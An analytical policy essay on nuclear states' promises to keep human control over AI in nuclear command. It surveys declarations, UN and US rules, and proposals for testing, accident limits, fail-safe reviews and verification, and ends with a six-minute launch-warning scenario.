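In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording, taken from accounts of the meeting, appears in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a collection of such commitments last reviewed in July 2026. The statement does not define control, provide a way to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking it. It also does not cover the warning, the assessment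 and the list of options that come before the decision.

Scharre and Depp, writing in War on the Rocks, call the statement a valuable first step. It was probably also an easy one. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand important decisions to anyone or anything else. In China, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has the authority to launch.

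President Trump reached his own understanding with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is broader than the 2024 statement because it extends to conventional war, but weaker because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. In the quoted remarks, Bessent neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier promise on nuclear weapons, and he does not define "major". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

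The details might come from a dialogue on AI that the two countries announced in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The two governments also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but the quoted passages do not specify whether a military false alarm would count.

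### What the nuclear states have promised

The table gives the other main declarations in the Arms Control Association's collection.

| State | Promise | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | Human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | August 2022 |
| Britain | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times | June 2022 |
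| China | People take ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons systems are under human control | November 2025 |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | February 2026 |
| United States | A human in the loop in every case, both for informing presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use and for carrying them out | May 2026 |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership | 2026 |
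| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use and urges all nuclear states to endorse it | In reply to a 2024 UN resolution |

Israel and North Korea are missing from the collection. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the forces' command system. "Automatic" may mean standing orders to officers rather than a machine, but either way the strike would not wait for a leader's decision.

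In 2022, the three Western states promised to keep people involved in informing a decision as well as in executing it. "Informing" is the most useful word in these texts because it should cover warnings and advice. The sentence that Xi accepted in 2024 does not cover warnings or advice.

The American promise has also become looser. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review kept a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 text omits those four words. The old text required a person at every critical step, but a single officer reading the computer's assessment aloud to the president might be enough to satisfy the new one. The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 text as a reaffirmation, and the drafters may not have intended any change.

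Russia objects to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. This criticism is correct, though it also suits Russia's preference for regulating itself.

### The United Nations, Congress and the Pentagon

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command. It urges "nuclear weapon States" that have not yet done so to publish policies on command systems that use AI. Such systems must "remain subject to human control and oversight" and must not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", as quoted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). The resolution covers the whole command system, including its communications, so it goes further than the Lima sentence. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding,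 and in treaty language "nuclear weapon States" usually means only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

Voluntary guidelines have made little progress. Kimball notes that a 2023 draft of an American declaration on military AI repeated the promise about "informing and executing", but that the current version omits it. A 2024 summit in Seoul restored the wording, with support from the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan.

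In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. This clause applies to the step after the president's decision, when officers send the order and crews turn their switches, but it does not restrict the software that advises the president.

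The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems dates from 2012. As revised in January 2023, it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve every shot. The directive exempts some human-supervised weapons from its senior review if they defend bases or crewed ships against attacks that leave people little time to react. It applies to weapons, so it does not cover software that only assesses warnings.

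### What the promises leave open

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* describes what the phrase has meant in nuclear practice: people verified and analysed information from the warning system, dealt with technical problems, and made the launch decisions. NORAD's staff performed the first two tasks in 1979 and 1980. The current promises reserve the launch decision for people, but none covers how people will remain able to do the other two tasks.

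Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks the greatest danger may be AI's influence on human decisions. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he warned that AI could change what commanders believe to be true and speed up their decisions without ever having authority over the weapons. Software can determine which warnings reach the president, which response is listed first, and whether the screen reads "attack confirmed" or "data consistent with an attack".

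The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises a similar concern about commanders under pressure who receive menus of responses from an algorithm. In Weiner's survey, more people declined to launch when the listed options included not launching. Choosing which options to list therefore gives some control over the decision, even if a person makes the final choice.

Most of the promises also don't specify when the person must decide. Under the automatic mode Lowther and McGiffin propose, the president would choose responses months before an attack, and the system would later authorise one. A supporter could argue that this keeps the decision under human control, as the Lima sentence requires. The mode might even satisfy section 1638 if crews still turned the switches. The UN resolution would be harder to satisfy, because the system would initiate the launch.

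### Tests, limits and reviews

Attendees at a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to put more AI into nuclear command. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), an article in the Arms Control Association's journal *Arms Control Today*, argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

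The older meaning of "in the loop" suggests testing whether crews can see the original sensor data without going through the AI, finish checking the data before the deadline, and recognise a wrong assessment. A government could measure the third ability by including false warnings in exercises. If crews rejected 29 false warnings in a row, it could be 95 per cent confident that they would reject at least nine in ten under the same conditions. The exercises would also need to simulate real attacks, since otherwise a crew that dismissed every warning would pass. The exercises would have to run on separate equipment, because test data caused the false alarm of November 1979.

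An article in War on the Rocks proposes a different standard, a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch. Suppose a serious false alarm reaches the warning officers once every five years, and the president would launch in response to one in ten of those they forwarded. If the officers caught nine in ten false alarms, there would be an average of one accidental launch every 500 years. If automation bias led them to forward 73 per cent, as in the earlier illustration, there would be one every 68 years. Both systems have a human in the loop, but only the first would meet a limit of, say, one accident in 200 years.

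Nobody could confirm that a system meets a limit on its accident rate by waiting for accidents. Engineers would have to estimate the chance of failure at each step and multiply the results, which gives a falsely low figure if one fault can defeat several steps. A limit would still force a government to estimate how often its officers accept a false alarm, whereas a promise of human control requires no such estimate.

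The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends that every nuclear state include AI in fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but AI may undermine both assumptions. Reviewers would also have to examine intelligence analysis and other software outside the command system that affects how leaders interpret a warning.

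Such a review might have caught the flaw in NORAD's test messages that contributed to the false alarms of June 1980. But a review only helps if someone fixes the problems it finds, and before the 1979 alarm NORAD had failed to get the money for a separate test computer.

### Restricting the advice itself

Kimball would go further and restrict some uses of AI. Software that assists with warning or launch would have no physical connection to launch authority. AI would not select targets for nuclear war plans or propose new ones during a war. This ban on AI targeting would remove the AI-generated menu of strike options, but AI could still filter and word the warning, so the ban solves only part of the problem.

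*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes closer oversight instead of a ban. The oversight would apply to any system that needs machine learning to function, carries the risks particular to AI, and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, even if a human is in the loop. These criteria would cover software that ranks nuclear responses, but it is less clear whether they would cover a filter that only reports missiles.

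Restrictions on advice could also make decisions worse. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president facing a warning will probably never have hours to decide or many experienced advisers, and that well-designed AI could help weigh the alternatives. This is a good reason to let AI help prepare options in peacetime, when people have weeks to check them, but a weaker reason to let it write new ones during an attack, when nobody has time to check.

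### Verification, secrecy and lost advantage

Arms control has usually depended on things that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can measure whether an officer seriously questioned a computer's advice. A government could also show inspectors one version of its software and run another. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may be unable to verify human control over one another's weapons.

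This objection is weaker against rules on launch authority than against rules on advice. If Russia secretly let AI launch its missiles, the United States would gain little by doing the same, because doing so would only add a second way to start a war by mistake. A country therefore has good reason to keep its promise even if it cannot check anyone else's. Rules on advice are harder to sustain, because each side may believe that the other's software gives it an advantage. Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting agreed limits.

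A country that explained how its software recognises a missile would help an enemy fool that software. But the country could disclose its procedures without disclosing its code, for example by announcing that independent reviewers examine the system every year. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) adds that the standards for testing commercial AI are already partly public. An agreement could refer to those standards more easily than to classified programmes.

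Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that policymakers may resist regulating unilaterally for fear of losing a strategic advantage. In nuclear warning, the loss would be small because extra speed adds little. Countries could also keep using AI for jobs such as predictive maintenance, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists among the opportunities for AI. The fear is more reasonable in conventional war. As the Pentagon connects its nuclear and conventional command systems, a rule written for one could slow the other.

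Some governments also want to keep their options open while the technology is changing quickly. Perry World House replies that armed forces adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it, so an agreement reached now would remain relevant for years. This argument is more convincing for nuclear command than for conventional forces, where the Pentagon is adopting commercial models quickly.

### An attack warning with six minutes left

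Suppose an American president has six minutes left to decide whether to launch. An AI system has combined satellite and radar data, estimated a 97 per cent chance that the attack is real, and ranked three nuclear responses. A warning officer suspects that one fault has affected both sets of data. Getting the original data will take two minutes, and comparing the two sets will take two more.

| Rule or proposal | What it would require | Could the president approve a launch at once? |
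|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | A person makes the decision | Yes |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | A person is involved | Yes |
| Section 1638 | People carry out the order | Yes |
| American promise of May 2026 | People help inform the president and carry out the order, though nobody has to check the AI's figure | Yes |
| UN Resolution 80/23 | Human control and oversight of the command system, if the United States adopts such a policy | Probably |
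| Directive 3000.09 | Nothing for the warning software | Yes |
| Kimball's restrictions | People select the targets, and the AI has no connection to launch authority | Yes |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues' test | Closer oversight of the AI before anyone uses it | Yes |
| Fail-safe review | An examination of the whole system before the crisis | Yes |
| Numerical limit | Evidence before the crisis that accidental launches are rare enough | Yes, if the system met the limit |
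| Test based on checking the original data | The officer finishes the comparison first | No |

Only the last rule would guarantee the officer four minutes, which would leave the president two. Fail-safe reviewers could recommend the same rule, but only before the crisis. If the AI had made a second doubtful claim that took the same officer another four minutes to check, there would not be time to check both. The rule would then need a default, and the safe default is not to launch on an assessment that nobody has been able to check.

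That default would be easiest to accept for a country whose submarines could retaliate later. A country that expected to lose most of its missiles within six minutes would have a strong reason to skip the check, whatever it had promised.
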